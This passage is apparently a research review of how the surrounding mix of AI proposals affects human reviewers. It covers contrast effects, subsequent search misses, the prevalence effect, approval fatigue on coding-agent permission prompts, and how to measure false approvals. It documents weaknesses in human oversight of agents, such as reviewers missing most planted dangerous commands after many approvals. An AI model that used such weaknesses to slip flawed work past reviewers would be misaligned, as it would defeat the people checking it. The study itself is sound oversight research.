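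Regular exposure to failures may also make them seem normal. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) reports 365 ratings of different types of agent failure. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less severe than people who had not, and they were more willing to delegate in future. This is only a correlation, and it could arise because people who like agents use them more and so run into more failures. But if familiarity does weaken the reaction, an experiment with newcomers will overstate how wary an experienced developer becomes after a broken patch.

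### When the failures come first

A reviewer may form an opinion of a system early and keep it. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) had people use an AI video-search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules. Everyone checked the same rules, but some started with rules that exposed the tool's weaknesses and others with rules that showed its strengths.

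People who saw the tool's weaknesses first made significantly fewer errors because they relied more on their own judgment, but they also underestimated what the tool could do. Those who saw its strengths first understood the tool better but trusted its answers too readily. In this study, early failures improved oversight, which is the opposite of what a contrast effect would produce.

Nourani and colleagues also describe work by Kim and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's reliance on a system, while later errors reduced it only temporarily. A queue that opens with obvious failures might therefore make reviewers cautious for longer than one in which the failures appear halfway through.

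Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues found much less of an effect in a larger follow-up, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, which included two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and they had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Some boxes fitted the face, some covered a quarter of it and some missed it altogether.

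In the first experiment, each person judged 40 images, and the AI placed 60% of the boxes correctly overall. For one group its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The order had a small but significant effect on how closely people's final boxes matched the AI's. It had small and inconsistent effects on how accurately people placed the boxes, and no effect on their stated trust in the model. In the second experiment, people completed two sessions and believed the second used an updated model. Whether the AI did better in the first or the second session had no effect on how much people agreed with it.

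Pesenti and colleagues point out that Nourani's participants chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the tool's output. Both differences matter for review. Someone who decides how much to inspect can respond to early failures by inspecting more, but someone with six seconds per image has little chance to. Reviewers can also easily judge a misplaced box without any opinion of the system that drew it. Their trust should matter most when checking is optional and slow, as it is with a long patch.

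*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes earlier research in which people gave the most recent outcome too much weight. A reviewer who did this would become stricter after a failure and relax after the next success, much as Dissanayake's participants seemed to do. The same reviewer would show almost no trace of the early errors in Beck's experiment, because a mixture of right and wrong suggestions soon followed them. But the paper also cites evidence that people give first impressions the most weight, so recency is only a possible explanation of the two results.

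### How opposing effects could cancel out

When early AI failures changed people's behaviour in these studies, people mostly became more cautious. They bid less for the tool, bet against the model or relied more on their own judgment, and they may have caught more defects straight after a visible failure. As explanations, distrust and brief alertness fit this pattern better than contrast and the gambler's fallacy. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because much of it is about whether people want to use a system, and the two experiments closest to a review queue found no difference on average.

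Contrast has not been tested well so far, because the emissions figures, face boxes and coding tasks all had a correct answer that a careful person could establish. Contrast appeared more clearly in the search experiments, where people rated documents for relevance and had no such answer. AI-written research ideas and design proposals are more like those documents than like emissions figures.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary how bad the accompanying proposals are and then count how often reviewers approve the same flawed one. Müller-Trede and colleagues varied how blatant the mistakes were but measured whether people would rely on the system afterwards. Dissanayake's team used glaring failures with no milder ones for comparison, and the early errors in Beck's experiment probably weren't obvious to everyone. A direct test would need at least three groups, each seeing either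 absurd, mildly flawed or ordinary proposals before judging an identical patch with a hidden fault.

An average effect of zero is ambiguous, because reviewers may react in opposite ways. Suppose reviewers normally approve a third of subtly flawed proposals. After a run of obvious failures, 40% of reviewers become more lenient, and their approval rate for these proposals rises by 9 percentage points. The other 60% become suspicious, and their rate falls by 6 points. The average change is zero, even though every reviewer's approval rate has changed.

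Such a split would make approval rates vary more from person to person after a bad start than after a good one. But this difference would be hard to detect in an experiment like Beck's, where each person judged only four wrong suggestions and individual rates would vary widely by chance alone.

Effects can also cancel over time. In Dissanayake's experiment, the detection rate was high right after a failure and very low one task later, so the average was close to the rate before the failure. If those two rates are real, the failure first improved detection and then worsened it, which the average doesn't show.

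It would be an odd coincidence, however, for the opposing effects to cancel exactly in one experiment after another. For quick checks against a clear right answer, the simpler explanation is that a few early failures have little lasting influence in either direction. Cancellation deserves more weight as an explanation for slower and vaguer judgments, which contrast and distrust can both influence more. It would also matter in practice, because usually only one person reviews a given proposal. If that person is among the lenient 40%, the caution of the other 60% does nothing to stop a flawed patch.

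## Do obvious faults use up the attention that subtle faults need?

Contrast and distrust change what a reviewer thinks of a proposal. Even when their opinion doesn't change, a reviewer can approve a flawed patch because they stop checking before they reach the faulty line. Radiologists have worried since the 1960s that finding one problem makes people stop looking too soon. More recently, researchers have studied how the number of faults affects people's chances of spotting each one, and much of this work is about airport security.

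### Two targets in one image

A radiologist who finds one abnormality in a scan is more likely to miss another in the same scan. Radiologists named this *satisfaction of search*, but many psychologists now call it *subsequent search misses* because satisfaction is only one possible cause. In *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) review three explanations and conclude that none fits all the evidence.

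The oldest explanation is that radiologists stop searching after the first find because it settles whether the scan is abnormal. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, which counts against this explanation. Later laboratory work gave it some support. People who searched for less time after a first find missed more second targets, even after researchers accounted for differences in how well people sustained attention.

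Another possibility is that people start looking for more of whatever they have just found. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first. But finding the first target still made people more likely to miss the second when the two were identical, so differences between targets can't fully explain the misses.

The first target may also keep taking up attention and memory. People do better at finding a second target if the first disappears from the image once they have found it. They are more likely to miss the second if their eyes land on it within about half a second of the first. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, so a reviewer who looks at every line of a patch may still not recognise a fault.

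Many laboratory studies have overstated the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) show why in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*. Suppose people find an easy target 90% of the time and a hard one 65% of the time, and finding one doesn't affect whether they find the other. In 1,000 images that contain both, they will find both in 585 and only the easy one in 315. Suppose also that they find the easy target first in 468 (80%) of those 585 images.

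The usual calculation includes only the images in which people found the easy target first. This gives a detection rate of 468/(468 + 315), or 60%, for the hard target, compared with 65% for hard targets that appear alone. The five-point drop comes entirely from leaving out the 117 images in which people found the hard target first, probably because it was easier to find than usual. When Becker and colleagues corrected for this in two of their own experiments, with 59 students in total, the apparent effect disappeared. In a third data set, from another laboratory, it shrank by about half but remained significant.

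The effect also remains after the correction in an experiment by Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Satisfaction of search*. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, and asked 60 people online to find them at about two photographs a minute. Easy faces stood out and hard faces blended into the background. Each main scene had three versions, with an easy face, a hard face or both, and each person saw only one version.

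People found the hard face 58.3% of the time when it appeared alone and 48.1% of the time when it appeared with the easy face. This comparison includes every image, whichever face people found first, so it avoids the bias that Becker and colleagues identified. When Hollingworth and colleagues counted only images in which people found the easy face first, people found the hard one 46.2% of the time. The corrected method predicts 55.4% if there is no effect.

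Early stopping seems to be a large part of the cause. People who missed a hard face had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they found nothing, but only 12.8 seconds if they found the easy face. People who tended to stop sooner after finding a face also showed a larger effect, though the correlation was modest (−0.32). Eighteen radiologists did the same task and found 68.5% of hard faces that were alone but only 50% of those accompanied by an easy one. The sample is small, and searching for faces in a forest differs from searching for tumours, but professional experience of searching images evidently didn't protect these radiologists from the effect.

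### Two faults in one patch, or two patches in one batch

These experiments most resemble the review of a single patch with two faults. Suppose a patch for the web shop crashes on startup and also rounds some refunds wrongly. The reviewer notices the crash, rejects the patch and never looks at the refunds. That rejection is correct, but a false approval can follow in the next round. Once the agent has fixed the crash, a reviewer who checks only that repair will approve a patch that still rounds refunds wrongly.

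Searching again after the obvious fault is fixed would probably help. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment in which the search ended as soon as people found one target, and the same image reappeared a few displays later with that target removed. People then found the remaining target as often as they found targets that had been alone from the start. A reviewer who reads the whole revised patch is in a similar position, but one who reads only the lines changed since the last version may never see the refund code.

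Two separate patches are different, because a reviewer who finds a fault in the first still has to judge the second. Any half-second lapse of attention after finding the first fault is over before the reviewer opens the second patch. Memory could still be a problem if the reviewer is working out how to explain the first rejection while reading the next patch. But in the coding experiment by Dissanayake's team, people caught silent defects about as often after repairing a visible failure as before. Subsequent search misses therefore give little reason to expect that a fault in one patch will hide a fault in another.

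Obvious faults matter more if the reviewer treats the whole batch as one thing to search. For example, an annotator might scan a page of 50 machine-suggested labels and click on the wrong ones. After finding three absurd labels, the annotator may feel that the page is done and move on. Any label they haven't clicked counts as approved, including the errors they missed.

### When faults are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In laboratory searches, rarity alone has raised the share of targets that people miss from 10% to 30–40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The paper's meta-analysis covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between a condition with targets in roughly half the images and one with targets in 30% or fewer.

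When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. This threshold rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while sensitivity didn't reliably change. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

The threshold in these studies is the amount of evidence people need to say that a target is present. In code review the target is a fault, so reviewers with a higher threshold will approve more patches. The prevalence effect therefore predicts stricter review when faults are more common, so a batch full of obviously bad proposals would make Δ negative.

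Checking identity documents closely resembles reviewing AI proposals, because the checker accepts or rejects each one. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals, too, miss fake IDs when fakes are rare.

The prediction for a mixed batch depends on which faults the reviewer counts. Suppose a batch of 20 patches contains ten absurd ones, one with a subtle fault and nine sound ones. The fault rate is 55% for the whole batch, but only 10% once the reviewer has thrown out the absurd patches. Reviewers who respond to the higher rate will search hard, while those who respond to the lower one may assume that any patch without a visible fault is probably fine.

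Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021), in *Great expectations*, describe how the second attitude could sustain itself. Two groups of students looked for T shapes among L shapes, without feedback. Every display contained one or two targets, but the researchers told one group that there might be none. When a display had a single hard target, this group found it 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other group. For single easy targets, the figures were 91% and 94%.

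The gap lasted through all 297 trials. Cox and colleagues suggest that people who give up early find mostly easy targets, which seems to confirm that hard ones are rare. If so, a reviewer who sees ten absurd patches might conclude that the faults in this batch are obvious ones, and Δ would be positive.

That is an extrapolation, because the experiment didn't vary the number of easy targets. Besides raising one group's expectations, the instructions gave those students a good reason to continue until they found a target, because they knew that every display contained one. The researchers also recruited the two groups one after the other instead of assigning students at random.

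### When faults are common

Other research predicts that people will judge more leniently when bad items are common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students hundreds of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call some purplish dots blue. They still did so when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered bonuses for consistency.

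*Prevalence-induced concept change* means that people widen a category as clear examples of it become rare, and narrow it as they become common. When blue dots went from 6% to 50% of the total, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If people judge "unacceptable patch" the way they judge "blue", reviewers who see a batch full of unacceptable patches will narrow the category and no longer count a borderline patch as unacceptable.

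In one of the experiments, which comes close to proposal review, participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 research studies. For some participants, clearly unethical studies became rare after the first 96. They then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous studies than they had at the start, while participants who saw a steady mix did not change. Ambiguous studies therefore had a better chance of approval when clearly unethical ones were common, which is what a positive Δ would look like.

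But an ambiguous research proposal differs from a patch with a hidden bug because the participants could see everything they needed to judge it and had to decide where to draw the line. Levari and colleagues point out that such questions have no objectively correct answer. Concept change could make a reviewer more tolerant of sloppy code or a weakly justified experiment, but it can't explain why a reviewer fails to notice that an order applies a discount twice.

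The prevalence effect and concept change seem to contradict each other. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback determines which one appears. They analysed 51 people's answers to a similar test, in which the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer borderline dots blue if they were told after each answer whether it was right, and more if they were not.

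The proposed explanation is that people without feedback can monitor only their own answers. When they notice they are saying "blue" less often, they compensate by saying it more. With feedback they can also monitor their errors, and when blue is rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". A reviewer without feedback who has rejected eight patches out of ten might feel they have been too harsh and let the next doubtful one through.

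If a fault is the target, these findings suggest the following changes in how people review:

| | Faults become rare | Faults become common |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each decision | More lenient | Stricter |
| No feedback | Stricter, or no change | More lenient, or no change |

The "no change" entries come from later tests. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to identify blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When blast cells were rare, both groups became more reluctant to report them if they received feedback, but shifted little or not at all without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study with images of skin lesions, found only a weak and statistically non-significant concept change without feedback.

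Real review queues don't match either row exactly. Automatic tests often confirm an obvious fault within seconds, but a reviewer who approves a subtle fault may hear about it weeks later or never. Reviewers therefore get the most complete feedback on the faults that need the least attention. This feedback could make them stricter about patches that look broken without changing how they judge patches that look fine.

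Reviewers may also be slow to adjust when the mix changes. In the blast-cell study, 12 novices first completed a block with feedback in which blast cells were rare, then one without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. They remained reluctant to report blast cells, and this did not change significantly over the 120 trials. A reviewer who has learned that faults are rare may also stay lenient at the start of a bad batch. Glaring failures would probably make the change easier to notice than it was with blood cells.

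### Fatigue and habitual approval

The best-known data on coding agents come from queues in which bad proposals are rare. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but only 61% of its plans, which set out what the agent intends to do. These rates don't show how carefully users check proposals, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and users may reject a plan just to ask for something different.

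Many users have stopped reading some prompts. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which approval was the wrong answer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

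Almost any developer who read such a command would presumably see the danger, so it counts as an obvious fault. Most testers probably didn't read it, or read it without thinking about what it would do. Once people approve prompts by reflex, it matters little whether a fault is obvious or subtle, because they have to pay attention to the prompt to notice either kind.

The decline in detection over a session has at least three possible causes. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester is more tired, has got used to pressing the same button, and has seen almost nothing worth rejecting. The published figures can't separate these effects.

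The early and late figures also come from different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when to make the switch, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. It also doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands. The decline could therefore reflect a lower approval threshold, lower sensitivity or both.

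Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers also had less reason to be careful than developers usually do, because they weren't working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

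If habit or low prevalence is the main cause, obviously bad proposals could improve review. Each rejection interrupts the run of approvals and reminds the reviewer that some requests are dangerous. The reviewer might then catch more of the subtle faults too, at least for the next few prompts, which would make Δ negative. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether earlier planted commands would have kept them reading.

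Fatigue could push Δ the other way, depending on how much work each rejection takes. A developer who spends five minutes explaining what is wrong with each of six bad patches reaches the seventh after half an hour of extra work. The seventh patch may look no better than it would have at the start, but the developer has less energy to check it. If rejecting a patch takes one click, the six bad ones take almost no effort and may even leave more time for the seventh.

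## How can the effect be measured in a real review queue?

To measure Δ directly, researchers can put proposals of known quality in a queue and let a computer choose their companions at random. For code review, they might prepare 40 target patches, half sound and half plausible but flawed, and vary three things:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Companions | Obviously bad, ordinary or strong |
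| Format | Side by side, or one after another |
| Stated source | Same system as the target, or different systems |

Every target should appear in all 12 combinations, but no reviewer should see the same target twice. Comparing targets shown with obviously bad companions to those shown with ordinary companions gives Δ. The strong companions help to separate explanations, because contrast predicts that reviewers will approve fewer targets after strong patches than after ordinary ones, while brief alertness after a failure predicts no such difference.

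A separate group of reviewers should first judge each patch on its own. The researchers could then count a companion as obviously bad only if, say, 95% of that group reject it within a minute. They also need flawed targets that roughly 40% of reviewers approve, because companions would have little effect on the approval rate if everyone already caught or missed the fault.

In the one-by-one format, some targets should come straight after the companions and others a patch or two later, to show whether an effect fades. In the side-by-side format, reviewers should answer yes or no for every patch instead of picking a winner.

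Rejecting a patch should take the same effort in every condition. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and those participants rejected significantly fewer suggestions. If reviewers had to explain each rejection, obviously bad companion patches would also create more work, and the researchers couldn't tell whether an effect came from contrast or fatigue.

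The companions' explanations should also be of similar length. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check another system's work, proposes that a long record of steps could either make errors harder to catch or raise doubts and lead to more rejections. Either could happen with human reviewers too.

### Separating leniency from missed faults

The sound targets show whether reviewers became more lenient or just missed more faults, because leniency would raise approvals of those targets too.

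Sensitivity is hard to calculate for one reviewer who has judged only a few targets. A reviewer who approves all five sound targets has an *H* of 1, which makes *d′* infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of targets, so *H* becomes 5.5/6, or 0.92. If the same reviewer approves two of five flawed targets, *F* becomes 2.5/6 and *d′* is 1.59. This estimate is still rough, and one different answer would change it a lot.

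A change of threshold isn't always a mistake. The same paper gives a formula for the best threshold, which for patches becomes:

best threshold = (share sound / share flawed) × (stakes for a sound patch / stakes for a flawed one)

The threshold here is how many times likelier the evidence must be in a flawed patch than in a sound one before the reviewer should reject the patch. The stakes are the difference in value between a right and a wrong decision. Suppose 80% of a system's patches are sound and the stakes are four times higher for a flawed one. The odds that a patch is sound are 4 to 1, so the best threshold is 4 × ¼ = 1. If three failures lower the expected share of sound patches to 62%, the best threshold drops to about 0.4, and the reviewer should reject on weaker evidence.

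This is why the experiment varies the stated source. If reviewers become just as strict when they believe the patches come from unrelated systems, the shift looks more like bias.

Side-by-side choices can create a false loss of sensitivity, because people may favour whatever appears first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging seems to solve this, but *OSCAR* (2026) shows that the average still understates how sharply a judge responds to differences in quality. For options of nearly equal quality:

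apparent sensitivity = true sensitivity × (1 − *D*²)

*D* is how much more often the judge picks the first position than the second when the options are equally good. A judge who picks the first 70% of the time has a *D* of 0.4 and seems 16% less sensitive than they are. If obviously bad companions made people less likely to read past the first patch, averaging would make that habit look like a real loss of sensitivity. The analysis should therefore include position as a separate term.

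Some false approvals have little to do with the AI, because the reviewer would have made the same mistake alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance of advice only where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's. Where nobody recorded a first answer, it estimates acceptance from a group that worked without AI. A similar group in an experiment on machine-suggested labels would show how many of the approved errors people tend to make without AI.

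### How many judgments the experiment needs

A common approximation for the number of independent judgments in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false approval rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the formula gives 384 and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so researchers should plan for about 390. Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number needed.

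Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because some reviewers are more lenient than others. If each reviewer makes *m* judgments in one condition and *r* is the correlation between them, the researchers should multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten judgments each and an *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45:

| Rise in false approvals | Independent judgments per group | Judgments at ten per reviewer | Reviewers per group |
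|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | About 390 | About 570 | 57 |
| 40% to 45% | About 1,530 | About 2,220 | 222 |

Beck and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.25, estimated from earlier annotations of similar tables, and calculated that they needed at least 2,750 people. With ten judgments each, that multiplier would correspond to an *r* of about 0.03.

Ten flawed targets per reviewer may be too many for code review. If a reviewer also judges ten sound targets and each target follows three companions, the reviewer reads 80 patches. With only two flawed and two sound targets each, the multiplier is 1.05 and the experiment needs about 205 reviewers per group, but each reads only 16 patches.

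Another option is to show every reviewer each type of companion proposal, on different days. Comparing reviewers with themselves removes lasting differences in leniency, so the experiment can be smaller. Without the gap between days, one type's influence might carry over to the next. In the German grant interviews, the previous candidate's influence had almost gone by the next day.

Explaining a rise in false approvals takes more data than detecting it. Suppose that changing the companions leaves reviewers' approval of sound targets at 75% but raises their approval of flawed ones from 40% to 50%. Their sensitivity, *d′*, then falls by 0.25. Detecting that fall with 80% power takes about 840 independent judgments of sound targets and 840 of flawed ones per group. With 390 of each, researchers would usually detect the rise in false approvals but would miss the fall in sensitivity about half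 the time.

Detecting a 10-point difference in Δ between the two formats takes about four times as many judgments as detecting an overall Δ of 10 points. A first experiment might therefore use only the one-by-one format.

The number of targets matters as well as the number of people. In the emissions experiment, accuracy was far lower on two of the ten tables than on the rest. If only a few flawed patches produced most of the false approvals, a study with a thousand reviewers would estimate the effect precisely for those patches but poorly for code review in general.

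### Using existing logs

Many organisations already have records of who reviewed what, in which order. An analyst can use them to estimate how the previous item affects approval of the current one:

approval = *a* + *b* × previous item's quality + *c* × current item's quality + controls

A negative *b* means that reviewers approve more after worse items, as contrast predicts. A positive *b* fits assimilation or distrust. The analyst should estimate *b* separately for flawed and sound items, and include a separate term for obviously bad preceding items, since a straight line may miss their effect.

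The previous *decision*, though every log contains it, is a poor substitute for the previous item's quality because it also reflects how generous the reviewer felt at the time. A generous spell can look like assimilation, as with the essay raters. If reviewers can revise their answers, the current patch may also have influenced the decision on the previous patch.

An independent measure of quality avoids these problems. Its main weakness is random error, which pulls *b* towards zero. If half of the variation in the measure is noise, the estimate will be roughly half the true value. With two independent measures of each item, an analyst can use one to correct for the noise in the other, a technique called instrumental variables.

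Adding the previous decision to the equation might show whether that decision has an effect beyond the previous item's quality, as a simple gambler's fallacy would predict. The result is unlikely to be conclusive, since even Chen, Moskowitz and Shue couldn't completely rule out contrast effects.

Sorting a queue by quality or topic puts similar patches next to each other. If a dashboard lists the riskiest patches first, for example, bad patches will follow other bad ones. Unless the analyst measures the current patch's quality perfectly, the previous patch's quality will be a partial proxy for it. That pushes *b* upwards and can hide a contrast effect.

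The mix of asylum cases could also drift over time, even though courts assigned cases to judges at random, so Chen, Moskowitz and Shue controlled for the recent approval rates of other judges in the same court. An analyst of a patch queue could similarly control for how often other reviewers had recently approved the same agent's work.

Resubmitted work can look like a contrast effect. When a reviewer rejects a patch, the agent may send a repaired version minutes later. If the reviewer approves it because it is better, the log still shows an approval right after a bad patch. Controlling for the current patch's quality helps only if the quality measure captures the repair. It is safer to exclude resubmissions from the main analysis but still count them as the previous item when analyzing the next review.

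A similar problem arises when reviewers choose their own items. After an exhausting rejection, a developer may pick a short, simple patch and approve it. The best records therefore come from systems that assign the next item automatically and don't allow skipping.

Reviewer averages can create a negative correlation out of nothing. Analysts often subtract each reviewer's average approval rate to remove differences in leniency. Suppose a reviewer sees three patches and approves exactly one. If the approved patch was the first, the other two must be rejections, so an approval seems to make the next one less likely. Even if every decision were a coin toss, subtracting the average of *n* decisions would produce a correlation of −1/(*n* − 1) between any two of them:

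| Decisions in the sequence | Correlation created by subtracting the average |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 12 | −0.09 |
| 100 | −0.01 |

One solution is to control for the reviewer's average across all their decisions except the current one. Using the previous patch's quality also helps, because when patches are in random order, that quality doesn't depend on what the reviewer decided.

Two checks can expose many of the remaining problems. The first is to test whether the *next* item's quality appears to affect the current decision. If reviewers can't change their answers, it can't, so an apparent effect suggests that the queue was sorted. The second is to shuffle the recorded order within each session many times and re-estimate *b* each time. The estimate from the real order should stand out from the shuffled ones.

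Some existing data on AI outputs would suit this analysis well. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate five language models' responses to a task from their own occupation. The order was fixed for the first 12,640 ratings and random for another 48,205. The researchers adjusted the fixed-order ratings for the average effect of each position. This barely changed their main result, the rate at which success falls as tasks get longer.

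Adjusting for position doesn't remove the influence of the previous response, because the adjustment treats all responses in third position alike, whether the second was excellent or useless. An analyst could look for that influence in the randomly ordered ratings. The quality of the previous response could be measured by its model's average score on other tasks. The ratings could reveal a shift in judgment but not a rise in false approvals, because they record whether a manager would accept the work, not whether it contained a hidden fault.

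### Finding out which proposals were flawed

To count false approvals, researchers need to know which approved proposals should have been rejected. Planting faults is the clearest way to know this, and researchers can put the same flawed patch into many different batches. Planted faults are informative only if they resemble real ones, as those in the emissions experiment did. Beck and colleagues took the correct values for that experiment from a two-step expert review. In a live queue, researchers also need a safeguard that stops a planted patch from reaching customers if a reviewer approves it.

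Later failures, such as a crash or an emergency fix, reveal faults that nobody planted. But they can take months to appear, and they reveal little about rejected patches, which nobody runs. Suppose reviewers see 50 flawed and 50 sound patches with each kind of companion:

| Companions | Flawed approved | Sound approved | Flawed share of approved patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 35 | 36% |
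| Obviously bad | 25 | 39 | 39% |

The share of flawed patches that reviewers approve rises from 40% to 50%. But the failure rate among approved patches rises only from 36% to 39%, because reviewers also approve more sound ones. A manager who watches only failures after release could easily miss the change. Running a random sample of the rejected patches in a test environment would give an estimate of how many were flawed, which is needed to calculate the false approval rate.

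Second reviews are easier to arrange, but a second person may miss the same subtle fault. They work better for judging the quality of the previous item, because the analyst mainly needs to know whether it was poor. The second reviewer should see the item in a different batch and shouldn't know the first decision. Otherwise the same surrounding items could distort both judgments, or the first reviewer's opinion could influence the second.

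### Correcting scores for their order

Where reviewers give scores instead of yes or no, statisticians can try to remove the influence of order afterwards. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, estimate each item's quality while allowing a rater's severity to depend on the item just before it:

average extra severity = *ρ* × previous item's quality

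A positive *ρ* means the rater is harsher after a good item (contrast), and a negative *ρ* means the rater is more lenient (assimilation). Each rater has their own *ρ*. The model also allows raters in general to become better or worse at telling items apart as they go.

The researchers tried it on 100 people who each rated ten smells. People distinguished between the smells better as they went on, peaking around the eighth or ninth. Some people's estimated *ρ* was larger than 1 in absolute value, but even those estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Ten items per person are evidently too few to tell whose scores need correcting. Allowing for order improved the model's predictions only slightly compared with allowing for how individual raters reacted to individual smells.

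Wang and Pananjady offer a simpler correction, based on their formula *r*/(*t* + 1) for the score of an item that ranks *r*th from the bottom among the first *t*. For each score, their algorithm finds the rank for which the formula gives the closest value, then inserts the item at that rank among the earlier ones.

Suppose four research ideas get scores of 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.40, in that order. The fourth idea has the lowest raw score. But we can expect a fourth idea to score 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 or 0.80, depending on its rank among the four, so 0.40 means second from the bottom. The algorithm therefore places it above the first idea, which got 0.50 only because the reviewer had nothing to compare it with.

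If scores follow the formula exactly, the algorithm recovers the true ranking. If each score can be off by up to *δ* and the items arrive in random order, the average error in rank, as a share of the number of items, is at most a constant times *δ*. Wang and Pananjady prove that, in general, no method can improve on this bound except by reducing the constant. Raw scores do much worse for the first item, whose expected error stays large even when *δ* is tiny. These results describe how errors grow, but don't give a specific accuracy for a batch of ten.

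The guarantees also depend on strong assumptions. The reviewer must know how each item compares with all the earlier ones, and the errors in different scores must be unrelated. The formula leaves out any pull towards the previous score and assumes the reviewer starts with no expectations.

To allow for experience, Wang and Pananjady add *n*₀ imaginary earlier items, which changes the formula to *r*/(*n*₀ + *t* + 1). Someone has to choose *n*₀, and a larger value means less correction. The choice mattered a great deal on the scores from their own circle experiments. When every possible order of five circles was equally common, raw scores did well and the algorithm over-corrected, especially with a small *n*₀. When large circles followed small ones or other large ones, an *n*₀ of 5 or 10 improved on the raw scores, but an *n*₀ of zero left large errors.

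They recommend using the algorithm to supplement the scores, not replace them. A research lead could take a second look at any idea whose corrected rank differs sharply from its raw one. The method is of little use for permission prompts, which produce no scores.

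## Would an AI first pass remove the effect?

In many queues, a model screens or scores the proposals before a person sees them. For the web shop, a model might read twelve patches, throw out four that crash and score the rest, so the developer sees only eight. The developer can't compare these eight with the crashing patches, but the model could. If a flawed patch got a good score because the model had just read the four that crash, removing those four afterwards won't correct the score.

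### Models that judge one item after another

An early test used models that are now far out of date. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Llama 2 models score batches of documents from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. Each batch opened with four or eight documents that were either all irrelevant or all perfectly relevant. The documents that followed were the same in either case, and all had a true score of 2.

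Across ten topics, GPT-4o scored the later documents an average of 1.67 after four irrelevant documents and 1.08 after four perfect ones. This 0.6-point gap is about twice the one for people in the similar experiment by Scholer's team. No batch opened with an ordinary mix, so the gap could come mostly from harsher scoring after perfect documents. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model also showed contrast, but the larger Llama model showed the opposite effect in the longest batches.

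*The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) tested something closer to a plausible but flawed proposal. Nine models and 540 people rated the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments. The models saw three articles at a time: one accurate, one containing convincing misinformation, and a third that was either obviously false or picked at random. On one topic, GPT-4o rated the convincing misinformation 3.51 out of 5 when the third article was obviously false and 3.02 when it was random.

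The published results for two of the nine models contain errors. Most of Claude 3 Haiku's ratings are copies of Llama 3 70B's, and some of Claude 3 Sonnet's test statistics contradict its averages. That leaves 21 comparisons for the other seven models. The misinformation got a significantly higher rating beside the obviously false article in 12 of them and a significantly lower rating in three. People showed the effect too, but less consistently.

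Newer models also show contrast when they judge research proposals. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) tested three models, each of which accepted or rejected the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two showed a similar pattern.

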